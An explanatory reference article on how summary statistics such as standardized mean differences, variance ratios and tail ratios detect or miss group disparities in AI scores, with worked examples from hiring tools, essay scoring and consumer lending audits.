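# Which Summary Statistics Detect Group Disparities in Continuous AI Outputs

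## What is a disparity in scores, rankings or graded judgments?

A group disparity is a difference between groups of people in a system's outputs about them, whether or not the difference is unfair. Many AI systems that assess people produce a score, a rank or a grade, so an auditor comparing two groups has to compare two distributions of outputs. Auditors usually summarize the comparison in one or two numbers, such as a standardized mean difference, a variance ratio, a tail ratio, a distance between distributions or the result of a statistical test. Two auditors who choose different numbers can reach opposite conclusions from the same scores.

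Suppose a hiring tool scores 10,000 applicants from group A and 10,000 from group B on a scale of 0 to 100, and both groups average 50. The standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and the usual measure of spread) is 8 points for group A and 12 for group B. If both sets of scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, the top 2% of all applicants are the roughly 400 people who score above 71.5, of whom about 365 come from group B and 35 from group A. An employer who interviews only the top 2% will therefore meet few people from group A, while an auditor who compares averages will find no gap. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023), a critique of the metrics in New York City's hiring-tool law, gives an example of this kind, with two normal curves centred on 50 and a growing difference in spread.

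### Density, CDF, quantile and tail

Suppose two groups of ten applicants both have an average score of 50. Group A scores 38, 42, 45, 47, 49, 51, 53, 55, 58 and 62, and group B scores 20, 30, 38, 44, 49, 51, 56, 62, 70 and 80.

The density is the share of a group per point of score. Eight of A's ten applicants score between 40 and 60, so A's density there is 0.8 divided by 20 points, or 0.04 per point. Four of B's ten do, so B's density there is 0.02. With many applicants, the density becomes a smooth curve, and the area under it between any two scores is the share of the group that scored between them.

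The cumulative distribution function (CDF) gives the share of a group at or below each score. At a score of 60, the CDF is 0.9 for group A and 0.7 for group B. A quantile is the score that corresponds to a given share. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann, 2024) defines it as the lowest score at which the CDF reaches that share. By this definition, the 90% quantile is 58 for group A and 70 for group B. The 50% quantile is the median.

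A tail is whatever lies beyond a stated cut-off, high or low. The cut-off has to be stated, because the comparison depends on it:

| Cut-off | Group A at or above it | Group B at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 50 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 60 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 70 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

If an employer passes everyone who scores 40 or higher, group A has the higher pass rate. With the same scores and a cut-off of 60, group B has the higher pass rate, and at 50 the rates are equal.

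### Parity at every threshold

What would it mean for such scores to show no disparity at all? Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, require the score to be statistically independent of group membership. For two groups, this amounts to

P(score ≥ z | group A) = P(score ≥ z | group B), for every z.

In words, for any cut-off z, the same share of each group reaches z. Strictly, independence requires equal shares in every possible set of scores, such as "between 31 and 34, or above 90", but checking every cut-off is enough because the CDF fully determines a distribution. If a score meets this definition, any pass/fail rule that applies one cut-off to both groups passes them at equal rates.

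For a yes/no output, this long list of conditions reduces to the requirement that the share of "yes" be the same in both groups. If "no" is coded as 0 and "yes" as 1, the other conditions hold automatically, because everybody scores at least 0 and nobody scores above 1. The share of "yes" is also the average of the zeros and ones, so comparing averages captures any difference between the two groups' outputs.

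Each further level of output adds an equation. A four-step grade from "weak" to "excellent" needs three, and whole-number scores from 0 to 100 need a hundred. A score that can take any value in a range needs one for each of uncountably many cut-offs. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as the main obstacle to building a learning algorithm around the definition, and they avoid it by rounding scores to a grid. Rankings fit the same scheme. *FAIRE* (2025), a benchmark of résumé screening by language models, has the model either score each résumé or rank a batch of five. Five places need four equations, which require equal shares of each group in first place, the top two, the top three and the top four. A ranking omits the margin between résumés, so a narrow win and a wide one both appear as first place.

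Equal means are a much weaker condition than identical distributions. In *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) call equality at every threshold "strong demographic parity" and treat equal means as a relaxation of it. They note that parity at one threshold does not guarantee parity at another. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) also notes that identical distributions have identical means but that the converse fails, as the ten-person groups above show. Even so, most earlier work measures disparity by the difference or ratio of two means, according to Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024) in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*. Comparing means is harmless for yes/no outputs, which may be where the habit comes from.

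When an auditor knows that a tool's user always interviews applicants who score above 70, the equation matters at 70 and not at 35. Often, though, nobody knows the cut-off. Becker and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a criminal-risk score that one organisation developed to support decisions made by others. They add that some scores are never compared with a cut-off because a lender uses them to set a price. Agarwal and colleagues observe that practitioners often resist tools that give a yes or no, since these limit their autonomy, and accept scores and rankings more readily. Hiring software can also be developed by one company and used by others. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday must face claims that its AI-powered software screened out applicants at other companies.

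Almost no real system will satisfy the full condition exactly, so it is more useful as a baseline for measuring how far apart two groups are and at which scores they differ.

### Disparity and unfairness

A departure from that zero point is not necessarily an injustice. Becker and colleagues, who work at the German credit bureau SCHUFA, write "disparity measure" where others write "fairness measure", because even a large gap may have an explanation or justification that is not in the scores. If two groups really differ in the outcome a score predicts, a perfectly accurate score will violate parity.

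People who build mental and school tests take a similar view. The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019) quotes the profession's 2014 testing standards, under which a group difference should trigger closer scrutiny but does not in itself show bias. Experts reserve the word "bias" for cases where two people of equal ability earn different scores because they belong to different groups, as Cambridge Blog's *understanding bias in intelligence academic and cognitive tests* (2020) explains. The Council likens blaming a test for unequal schooling to blaming a thermometer for global warming. That comparison is reasonable for a test that has been checked for accuracy, but one cannot assume that a new hiring tool has been.

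Overall approval rates can also match when the rates within subgroups differ. In an example from Ghassemi and colleagues, a lender approves 50% of men and 50% of women. Among high earners, it approves 80% of the men and 60% of the women; among middle earners, 60% and 40%; and among low earners, 40% and 20%. The men's rate is 20 points higher at every income level, and the overall rates match only because 60% of the women are high earners, compared with 10% of the men. If applicants at the same income level are equally qualified, this lender appears to discriminate against women despite the equal overall rates.

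Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, found the same kind of cancellation in scores from real models. They had language models, some of which also read images, score résumés from 0 to 100. They then split the effect of gender or race on the scores into three parts: one that runs through education and experience, one that runs through names and addresses, and a direct effect that neither route explains. In 6 of 120 evaluations, the total effect was close to zero because the direct and indirect effects offset each other. In 6 others, the effect ran through education and experience alone, which an employer might be able to defend. Yu and colleagues stress that which routes count as unfair is a normative question that their statistics do not answer.

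### Two groups of people, or one document under two names

A name-swap test avoids part of this difficulty by holding qualifications fixed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen language models on pairs of candidate profiles with the same education, work history, age and gender. One profile in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other had a distinctively White name. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, deciding whether to advance each candidate to a phone screen. Because only the name differs within a pair, a consistent gap between the two groups must come from the name.

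An auditor needs to compare real groups to learn how applicants fare, and to swap names on résumés to learn whether the model reacts to a name. Applicants who differ in race or gender may also differ in schooling, years of experience and address, and a group comparison reflects all of these differences. Yu and colleagues argue that pasting names onto résumés breaks the natural links between these attributes, so they drew their 60,884 synthetic résumés from US population statistics. A model could pass a name-swap test perfectly and still give two real applicant pools very different scores, or it could give the pools matching scores while marking individuals down for their names.

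The swap also yields paired data, with two outputs for each document, which can show changes that cancel out in group totals. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model that Gao and colleagues tested, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The name changed the answer in 1,396 pairs, but the callback gap of 2.12 percentage points reflects only the difference of 510. Group averages can hide changes in graded outputs in the same way. In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), language models scored the fit of the same résumés under names from eight race-and-gender groups. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the group averages on one set of plain résumés were within 0.2 points of each other. Yet across the study's tests on plain résumés, the score varied across names in almost half the cases, and by two points or more in about one in twenty. Some of that variation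 may be noise in the grading, which is a reason to compare it with what chance alone would produce.

### The size of a gap and the role of chance

A statistical test addresses the question of chance and leaves the size of the gap to other measures. Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which discards every pair where both candidates got the same answer. If b pairs favour one name and c pairs favour the other, the test statistic is

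(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 would arise less than 5% of the time if names made no difference. The size of the gap is simply (b − c) divided by the number of all pairs. For GPT-3.5-turbo the statistic comes to about 186. Now imagine a small audit of 240 pairs in which 10 favour the White name and 4 favour the Black name. The gap is 2.5 points, larger than GPT-3.5-turbo's, but the statistic is only 1.8 and the auditor cannot rule out luck.

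With enough data, even a small difference can be statistically significant. Gemini-2.5-flash favoured Black-named candidates by 0.37 points, a net difference of about 90 pairs out of 24,024. This was significant at the 5% level, though not after a correction for testing fourteen models. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference. As the American Statistical Association explains in *The ASA Statement on p values Context Process and Purpose* (2017), it measures neither the size of an effect nor its importance. Gao and colleagues set the models to answer deterministically, so chance came mostly from which postings, names and work histories they drew.

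### Three example cases

Statistics are easier to compare on equal terms when the true distributions are known. In this reference's worked example, group A's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 (variance is the square of the standard deviation). Group B's scores are also normally distributed but differ from A's in one of three ways.

| Case | Mean of group B | Variance of group B |
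|---|---|---|
| Shift | 0.2 | 1 |
| Spread | 0 | 1.2 |
| Combined | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The mean and variance of a normal distribution determine it completely, so two normal groups can differ only in mean, variance or both. The share of a normal group at or below a score z is Φ((z − μ)/σ), where μ is the group's mean, σ its standard deviation and Φ the standard normal CDF. If group A averages 50 on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 10, group B averages 52 in the shift case and has a standard deviation of just under 11 in the spread case. Real AI scores are not exactly normal, because they have a floor and a ceiling and often bunch at round numbers.

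Parity fails in all three cases, but at different cut-offs. In the shift case, a larger share of group B than of group A clears every cut-off. In the spread case, group B has the larger share above any cut-off higher than 0 and the smaller share above any cut-off lower than 0, and the shares are equal at 0. In the combined case, group B's higher mean and wider spread both increase its share above high cut-offs, and group A has the larger share only where the cut-off is so low that nearly everyone passes.

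## What does a standardized mean difference show, and what can it miss?

A two-point gap between group averages means little until one knows how much the scores vary. It is large if most people score within three points of one another, and hardly noticeable if they are scattered from 0 to 100. The standardized mean difference (SMD), which statisticians often write as d, takes this into account by dividing the gap by a standard deviation:

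d = (mean of group B − mean of group A) / standard deviation

The standardized mean difference (d) has no units, so an auditor can compare a gap in interest rates with a gap in test marks. In the shift case, where group B averages 0.2 higher and both groups have a standard deviation of 1, d is 0.2.

### Which standard deviation?

Auditors commonly use one of three denominators. The pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two groups' variances, weighted by group size. The reference-group standard deviation is calculated from one group's scores, usually the majority's. The whole-population standard deviation is calculated from everyone's scores, so it includes the gap between the groups as well as the spread within them.

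When the groups have similar spreads and the gap is small, the choice hardly matters. With unequal spreads it can decide the result. Take the hiring tool from the first section, with standard deviations of 8 points for group A and 12 for group B, but suppose that group A averages 50 and group B averages 53. The gap is 3 points, and with equal numbers of applicants d could be any of these:

| Denominator | Standard deviation | d |
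|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 | 0.38 |
| Group B | 12 | 0.25 |
| Pooled | 10.2 | 0.29 |
| Whole population | 10.3 | 0.29 |

Some US lenders use a threshold of 0.30 for d. An auditor who investigates any tool above that threshold would investigate this one if d is computed with group A's standard deviation, but clear it if d is computed with any of the others. When the denominator is the whole-population standard deviation, d also depends on the mix of applicants. If 90% of them come from group A, that standard deviation falls to about 8.5 and d rises to 0.35. If 90% come from group B, d is 0.26. The two score distributions are the same in both cases. Dividing by a reference group's standard deviation avoids this problem, but somebody has to choose the reference group. A published d is hard to interpret without its denominator, and it helps to report the two means and standard deviations beside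 it.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels are conventions for researchers who have no better basis for judging a gap's size, and Cohen did not derive them from the harm a gap causes. Professional score auditors often set their own thresholds, which range from 0.1 in some essay scoring to 0.30 in some lending.

### Two normal curves with equal spread

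The standardized mean difference, d, is most informative when both groups' outputs are normally distributed with the same variance. The two distributions then differ only in position, so d determines everything else about how the groups compare.

Suppose someone picks one person at random from each group. How often will the member of group B have the higher score? The difference between the two scores is itself normal. If σ is the common standard deviation, the difference has a mean of dσ and a variance of 2σ², because the variances of independent scores add up. Its mean is therefore d/√2 of its own standard deviations above zero, and

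P(B outscores A) = Φ(d/√2).

For Cohen's three values, this gives 56%, 64% and 71%. The translation is useful because a reader who doesn't know what a standard deviation is can still understand "56 times out of 100".

The same d also determines the pass rates at every cut-off. If d is 0.2, 58% of group B clears a cut-off that 50% of group A clears, and 3.2% of group B clears a cut-off that 2% of group A clears. Group A's impact ratio is 0.86 at the first cut-off and 0.63 at the second, so a gap that is "small" by Cohen's convention satisfies the four-fifths rule at one cut-off and fails it at the other. An auditor who knows d can work this out, but it isn't apparent from the value 0.2 alone.

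Estimates of d are also fairly stable in small samples because every score contributes to them. Group A's pass rate at the higher cut-off is less stable. With 100 people in each group, only about two from group A would pass, so one more or one fewer would change that rate by half.

### Equal means, unequal scores

Few real scores meet these conditions. In the spread case, the two means are equal, so d is exactly 0 with any denominator, and a random member of B has exactly a 50% chance of outscoring a random member of A. But a cut-off that admits 2% of group A admits 3.0% of group B.

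In the combined case, d is between 0.18 and 0.20, depending on the denominator, and the chance of outscoring is 55.4%. Neither is higher than in the shift case, where they are 0.20 and 55.6%. But 4.5% of group B clears the high cut-off, compared with 3.2% in the shift case. An auditor relying on d would call the combined case slightly milder, even though an employer hiring from the top would find a much wider gap.

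If scores run from 0 to 1, a group's mean equals its pass rate averaged over every cut-off from 0 to 1. The difference between two groups' means is therefore the average gap in their pass rates, so gaps in opposite directions at different cut-offs cancel.

*Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy example. (ΔDP is a common machine-learning name for a gap between groups in mean scores or pass rates.) The five people in one group score 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, and all six people in the other score 0.5. Both means are 0.5, although four of the five people in the first group score lower than everyone in the second. With a cut-off between 0.4 and 0.5, 20% of the first group and 100% of the second pass, a gap of 80 percentage points over one tenth of the scale. With a cut-off between 0.5 and 0.9, 20% of the first group and nobody in the second pass, a gap of 20 points in the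 other direction over four tenths of the scale. The two gaps cancel exactly when each is multiplied by the width of its range.

Han and colleagues use the unstandardized gap, but standardizing it would not change the result, because zero divided by a standard deviation is still zero. (The second group's standard deviation is also zero, so it cannot be the denominator.) The formula for how often one group outscores the other fails here too, giving 50% when a random member of the first group outscores a random member of the second only 20% of the time. The example also qualifies the point about small samples, since a single unusual score is enough to hide four low ones.

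A trained model can also have a standardized mean difference (d) near zero while its scores are distributed differently across groups. Han and colleagues trained a neural network on US census survey data about employment, then trained another version with a penalty on the gap between men's and women's mean scores. The penalty almost closed that gap, but the two score distributions still differed. Any developer who tunes a model until d reaches zero runs this risk, because matching the means is easier than matching the distributions. Han and colleagues recommend measuring the area between the two groups' distribution curves instead.

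### Machine scores against human scores

Researchers who evaluate automated essay scoring also report SMDs, but often to compare the machine's scores with human raters' scores for the same work, rather than one group's scores with another's. They do this either for all students or within one group at a time. The Texas Education Agency, for instance, lists the SMD as one of three metrics for evaluating its hybrid scoring of state tests, along with exact agreement and an agreement statistic called quadratic weighted kappa.

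Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, calculate the within-group version by expressing each machine score as a number of standard deviations from the machine's overall average, doing the same for the human scores, and averaging the machine-minus-human difference within each group. A result of −0.2 means that, relative to everyone else, the machine places the group a fifth of a standard deviation lower than the human raters do. They treat a value above 0.1 or below −0.1 as a reason for further evaluation, a threshold they credit to a 2012 framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer. Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, give 0.15 as a commonly accepted limit and apply it to all the essays on a given question.

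Loukina and colleagues' data from a test of spoken English show how different the two questions are. Human raters marked 26,710 responses by speakers of six native languages on a scale of 1 to 4. German speakers averaged 3.35 and Japanese speakers 2.29. Calculated from the share of responses at each mark, the d between these two groups is about 1.7, well above what Cohen's convention counts as large. A machine that copied the human marks exactly would reproduce this entire gap, but its within-group SMDs would all be zero.

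Loukina and colleagues also simulated a machine that assigns random scores, which should average about the same in every language group. But the within-group SMD was −0.78 for German speakers and 0.63 for Japanese speakers, because the random scores did not reflect a real difference in the human marks. Whether an auditor would approve the random scorer therefore depends on whether they want equal distributions or trust the human marks.

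Even the within-group version can raise a false alarm. In another simulation, Loukina and colleagues built scores from the human mark plus random noise, with no information about anybody's language. The SMDs for German and Japanese speakers were still −0.13 and 0.11, just over the threshold. The noise made the model underrate the best responses, many of which came from German speakers, and overrate the worst, many of which came from Japanese speakers. When they drew a sample in which all six groups had the same distribution of human marks, these SMDs fell below 0.02. A model trained on test-takers' countries still had high SMDs in that sample, so the matched comparison distinguished the biased model from the merely noisy one.

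Conversely, a tiny SMD for all students together can hide differences between groups. Kwako and Ormerod trained XLNet, a language model from 2019, to score persuasive essays by school students, and tested it on 10,356 essays. The model's average score differed from the human average by 0.01 standard deviations. But among students with the same human score, the model scored Black students 0.07 standard deviations lower than White students, and girls 0.06 higher than boys. Both differences widened gaps that already existed in the human scores. The differences are small, but Kwako and Ormerod point out that even a small difference on a high-school exit exam can stop some students from graduating.

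A test of more recent language models used other statistics altogether. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 score 541 essays by third- and fourth-graders in one US school district. About 40% of the children were English learners. Huang and Wilson compared the models with PEG, a conventional scoring system built on more than 800 linguistic features. For each group they calculated the quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 when machine and human scores agree perfectly and which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones:

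| System | Other students | English learners |
|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.63 | 0.54 |

All four systems agreed less well with the human rater on English learners' essays, but Huang and Wilson's further tests gave conflicting results on whether any system was worse for these students in particular. On a scale from 6 to 30, PEG's errors were about 0.7 points larger for English learners than for other students, while the language models' errors did not differ significantly between the two groups. Among essays with the same human score, however, being an English learner explained a further 0.9% to 1.6% of the variation in the language models' errors, which was significant, and no significant amount of the variation in PEG's.

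Huang and Wilson define the error in these tests as an absolute difference, which can show that a system is less accurate for English learners but not whether it scores them too high or too low. A within-group SMD would have been a useful addition despite its faults, because it would have shown the direction of the error.

### Interest rates and loan approvals

In lending, the SMD usually measures the gap between groups. The best-documented example concerns Upstart, a US platform that uses machine learning to assess applicants for consumer loans. Two advocacy organisations, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, worried that its use of education data would disadvantage communities of color. They and Upstart agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

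Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) defines the SMD as the protected group's average minus the comparison group's average, divided by the standard deviation across the whole population. Upstart's model predicted each applicant's risk of default and chance of early repayment, a pricing engine turned those predictions into an interest rate, and the applicant received an offer if the rate was below a lender's maximum. The monitor used SMDs for the predictions and interest rates. For approvals, it used an impact ratio, which is each protected group's approval rate divided by that of a fixed comparison group.

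The monitor reasoned that an SMD suits an output chosen from a range of numbers, such as an interest rate or a credit limit, or a score that somebody will combine with other information before deciding. An approval is a yes-or-no decision, so the two groups' approval rates can be compared without a standard deviation.

Relman Colfax treated a statistically significant gap as large enough to matter if the SMD was above 0.30 or the impact ratio was below 0.90. In the firm's experience, many lenders use these thresholds internally. The 0.90 threshold is stricter than the 0.80 of the four-fifths rule, partly because adjusting an automated model and testing the result is easier than redesigning a human hiring process.

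On applications from the first quarter of 2021, the impact ratio for approvals was below 0.90 for Black applicants compared with non-Hispanic white applicants, while the SMDs for default risk and interest rates were under 0.30 for every group. Under the monitor's rules, the impact ratio was low enough to start a search for an alternative model with a smaller disparity, but the SMDs alone would not have triggered one. The next report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), describes an alternative that would probably have been viable, although Upstart had updated its model by the time the analysis was complete. In data from the third quarter of 2021, the SMD of the model's risk scores for Black applicants was also over the threshold.

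The two thresholds can disagree even for normal distributions with equal variance. With a d of 0.30, the impact ratio is below 0.90 whenever the comparison group's approval rate is under about 84%. With a d of 0.20, it is below 0.90 whenever that rate is under about 71%. A lender that turns down many applicants can therefore stay well within the SMD threshold and still fail the ratio test. Relman Colfax adds that a low maximum interest rate leads to more denials and a larger approval gap, while a high maximum leads to more approvals and a larger gap in prices.

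Neither result amounts to a legal violation. The monitor did not adjust for income, credit history or other legitimate criteria because doing so could hide a disparity that a different model would avoid.

Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) about how US lenders test their models. Interviewees described testing with impact ratios, SMDs and other measures. No regulator prescribed these statistics, and firms set their own thresholds for further analysis. Several interviewees wanted clearer guidance. Interviewees also said that lenders do this work mainly because federal examiners expect it, and one lawyer at a lender said the firm would not review its models at all without the legal risk.

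Much of that pressure has now gone. It rested on disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group without a good enough justification. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that took effect on July 21, 2026, states that the main US law on credit discrimination does not authorize disparate impact claims. The bureau had already told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing such claims.

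The courts may strike down the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) describes a lawsuit by fair-housing groups and two companies, including BLDS, the firm of the statistician who advised Upstart's monitor. Written arguments run until January 12, 2027, and the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on October 29. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the credit law as covering disparate impact, regardless of the bureau's rule. The Supreme Court has also allowed these claims under the separate Fair Housing Act, so mortgage lenders still have a firm legal reason to measure disparities. For personal loans like Upstart's, the legal reason now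 depends largely on how courts read the credit law.

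## What do variance ratios and tail ratios add?

The hiring tool in the first section gives both groups an average score of 50, so the standardized mean difference is zero. But about ten times as many people from group B as from group A reach the top 2%. An auditor can measure the difference in spread with a variance ratio and the effect of that difference at a particular cut-off with a tail ratio.

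### The variance ratio and its logarithm

The variance ratio (VR) is one group's score variance divided by the other's:

VR = variance of group B / variance of group A

For the hiring tool, the variance ratio (VR) is 12² / 8², or 2.25. Because the VR squares the standard deviations, it makes a difference in spread look bigger than it does in points of score. Group B's standard deviation is 1.5 times group A's for the hiring tool, and less than 10% larger in the spread case, where the VR is 1.2.

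A VR of 1.2 is realistic. Del Giudice (2022) reports in *Measuring Sex Differences and Similarities* that variance ratios between men and women in large samples of personality and cognitive test scores are often below 1.2 and rarely above 1.5. Smaller studies produce more extreme ratios. For *Variance Heterogeneity in Published Psychological Research*, Ruscio and Roche (2012) collected group variances from 455 psychology studies. Among the studies that compared two groups, the median VR was 1.33, and 15% of the ratios were above 3. Chance explains some of these high ratios. When Ruscio and Roche simulated groups of the same sizes with equal true variances, 6% of the ratios exceeded 3, compared with 23% across all 455 studies.

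Ruscio and Roche always divided the largest variance by the smallest, so their variance ratio never falls below 1. That is fine for checking whether a statistical test's assumption of equal variances holds. But an auditor also wants to know which group varies more, so they should decide in advance which group's variance goes in the numerator.

The variance ratio (VR), group B's variance divided by group A's, is not symmetric around 1, the value for equal variances. If group B's variance is twice group A's, the VR is 2, which is 1 above parity. If it is half, the VR is 0.5, only 0.5 below parity. Taking the natural logarithm makes the scale symmetric, so the two values become 0.69 and −0.69, and equal spread becomes 0.

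The logarithm matters most when someone averages several ratios. Suppose an auditor examines two tools with VRs of 2 and 0.5. The average is 1.25, which suggests that group B's scores generally vary more. If the auditor puts group A's variance in the numerator instead, the ratios become 0.5 and 2, the average is still 1.25, and now group A seems to vary more. The logarithms average to 0 either way. *Caution on the Use of Variance Ratios* (1992) raised this problem with studies that pool many ratios, and pointed to mean logarithms as a way to avoid it.

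Some researchers instead take the logarithm of the ratio of standard deviations, which is half the log VR. *Differences in Variability*, a chapter of an online guide to effect sizes, gives a 95% confidence interval for the log ratio as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. An auditor can then convert both ends back into ratios.

### Tail ratios and their cut-offs

A tail ratio is the share of one group beyond a cut-off divided by the share of the other group beyond it. It is closely related to the impact ratio, which divides a group's passing rate by the rate of the group that passes most often and so cannot exceed 1. If group B's tail ratio above a passing mark is 2, group A's impact ratio is 0.5. An auditor might also use a tail ratio at the low end of the scale to see which group gets the worst scores more often.

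Both ratios compare shares of groups. Multiplying a tail ratio by the ratio of the group sizes gives the ratio of the number of people in the tail.

Auditors can set the cut-off at a fixed score, such as a pass mark of 70. They can also set it at a pooled percentile, meaning a percentile of everyone's scores combined, or at a percentile of one reference group. For the hiring tool, "the top 2%" could mean any of these:

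| Cut-off | Score | Share of A above it | Share of B above it | Tail ratio (B/A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2% of group A | 66.4 | 2.0% | 8.5% | 4.3 |
| Top 2% of all applicants | 71.5 | 0.36% | 3.7% | 10 |
| Top 2% of group B | 74.6 | 0.10% | 2.0% | 19 |

The scores are the same in every row, so a tail ratio reported for "the top 2%" is ambiguous by a factor of more than four unless the auditor says whose top 2% it is.

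A cut-off at a pooled percentile suits cases where an employer interviews a fixed share of applicants. Hedges and Friedman (1993) used this kind of cut-off in *Computing Gender Difference Effects in Tails of Distributions*. But it moves with the mix of applicants. If 90% of applicants came from group A, the pooled top 2% would start at 67.5, and the tail ratio would fall from 10 to about 5 even though neither group's distribution had changed.

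A reference-group cut-off does not depend on the mix of groups. Voracek, Mohr and Hagmann (2013), in *On the Importance of Tail Ratios for Psychological Science*, proposed a consensus method that places the cut-off a stated number of standard deviations above the mean of the lower-scoring group. Del Giudice prefers to keep the same reference group whichever mean is lower. This seems the better rule for audits, because the lower-scoring group may differ between tools, and there is no lower-scoring group when the means are equal, as they are here. Del Giudice also advises against Voracek and colleagues' benchmarks for small and large tail ratios, which they modelled on Cohen's, because a tail ratio depends heavily on the cut-off.

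### Tail ratios for two normal groups

If both groups' scores are normally distributed, their means and variances determine every tail ratio. By the formula in the first section, group A's share above a cut-off c is 1 − Φ(c), because A's mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1 in all three worked cases. Group B's share is 1 − Φ((c − m)/s), where m is B's mean and s its standard deviation. Dividing the second share by the first gives

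tail ratio = [1 − Φ((c − m)/s)] / [1 − Φ(c)].

Here m is 0.2 and s is √1.2 (about 1.095), except that m is 0 in the spread case and s is 1 in the shift case.

| Cut-off | Share of A above it | Shift | Spread | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.16 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 1.34 | 1.14 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 2.28% | 1.58 | 1.49 | 2.21 |
| 3 | 0.135% | 1.89 | 2.29 | 3.92 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.28 | 4.12 | 8.25 |

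In the spread case, group A's impact ratio is 0.88 at a cut-off of 1, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. At a cut-off of 2, the ratio is 0.67 and the tool fails the rule, although d is still exactly zero.

The two kinds of gap grow at different speeds. To see why, compare the densities of the two groups at a score x. The density of a normal curve falls off with the square of the distance from its mean. When only the means differ, the squares mostly cancel, and the logarithm of B's density divided by A's is

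d·x − d²/2,

which is a straight line in x. When only the variances differ, the squares do not cancel, and the logarithm is

(1 − 1/VR)·x²/2 − (log VR)/2,

which grows with the square of x. Tail ratios behave similarly because normal tails thin out so quickly that most people above a high cut-off are only just above it.

The match is rough at these cut-offs, but the pattern is visible in the table. As the cut-off rises from 1 to 4 standard deviations, the logarithm of the tail ratio in the shift case grows in nearly constant steps of 0.17, 0.18 and 0.19. In the spread case, the steps increase from 0.27 to 0.43 to 0.59.

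So a mean gap dominates near the middle and a variance gap dominates far enough out. The changeover comes where the shift and spread cases have the same tail ratio. Group B's share above c is 1 − Φ(c − d) in the shift case and 1 − Φ(c/√VR) in the spread case. These are equal when c − d = c/√VR, and therefore when

c = d / (1 − 1/√VR).

With a d of 0.2 and a VR of 1.2, the differences in means and variances matter equally at a cutoff about 2.3 standard deviations above group A's mean, which roughly 1% of group A exceeds. The difference in means matters more at lower cutoffs, such as when an employer interviews the top tenth of applicants, and the difference in variances matters more at higher ones, such as when a scholarship goes to one applicant in a thousand.

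Modest changes in d or the VR move the changeover point a long way. With a d of 0.2, the point is at 1.1 standard deviations if the VR is 1.5, but at 4.3 if the VR is 1.1. Fewer than one person in 100,000 in group A exceeds 4.3. With a d of 0.5 and a VR of 1.2, the point is at 5.7, so the mean gap matters more at any cut-off an employer could use.

### Reading means and variances together

The psychologist Alan Feingold argued in 1992 that research on gender differences in ability had focused on averages and so had implicitly assumed equal variances. He made the point again in the title of a later paper, *The additive effects of differences in central tendency and variability are important*. Baye and Monseur (2016) take up the same argument in *Gender differences in variability and extreme scores in an international context*.

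In the worked cases, the effects are roughly "additive" for the logarithms of the ratios, so the ratios themselves roughly multiply. Beyond 3 standard deviations, the ratio is 1.89 in the shift case and 2.29 in the spread case. Their product is 4.3, slightly more than the combined case's 3.92. Neither a d of 0.2 nor a VR of 1.2 would alarm many auditors on its own, but together they make group A about a quarter as likely as group B to clear that cut-off. Similarly, Hedges and Nowell (1995), in *Sex Differences in Mental Test Scores, Variability, and Numbers of High-Scoring Individuals*, estimate that a mean difference of 0.3 standard deviations and a variance difference of 15% could put 2.5 times as many males as females in the top 5%, and more than six times as many in the top 0.1%.

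The gaps in mean and variance can also have opposite effects on the tail ratio. If group B in the combined case instead averages 0.2 lower than group A, with its variance still 1.2 times as large, its tail ratio is 0.86 above a cut-off of 1, 0.98 above 2 and 1.29 above 3. An auditor who looked only at d would conclude that B is at a disadvantage, which is wrong for the highest scores. One who looked only at the VR would expect more of B at the top and would be wrong about most of the other scores. An auditor who counted passes at a cut-off of 2 would find almost no disparity.

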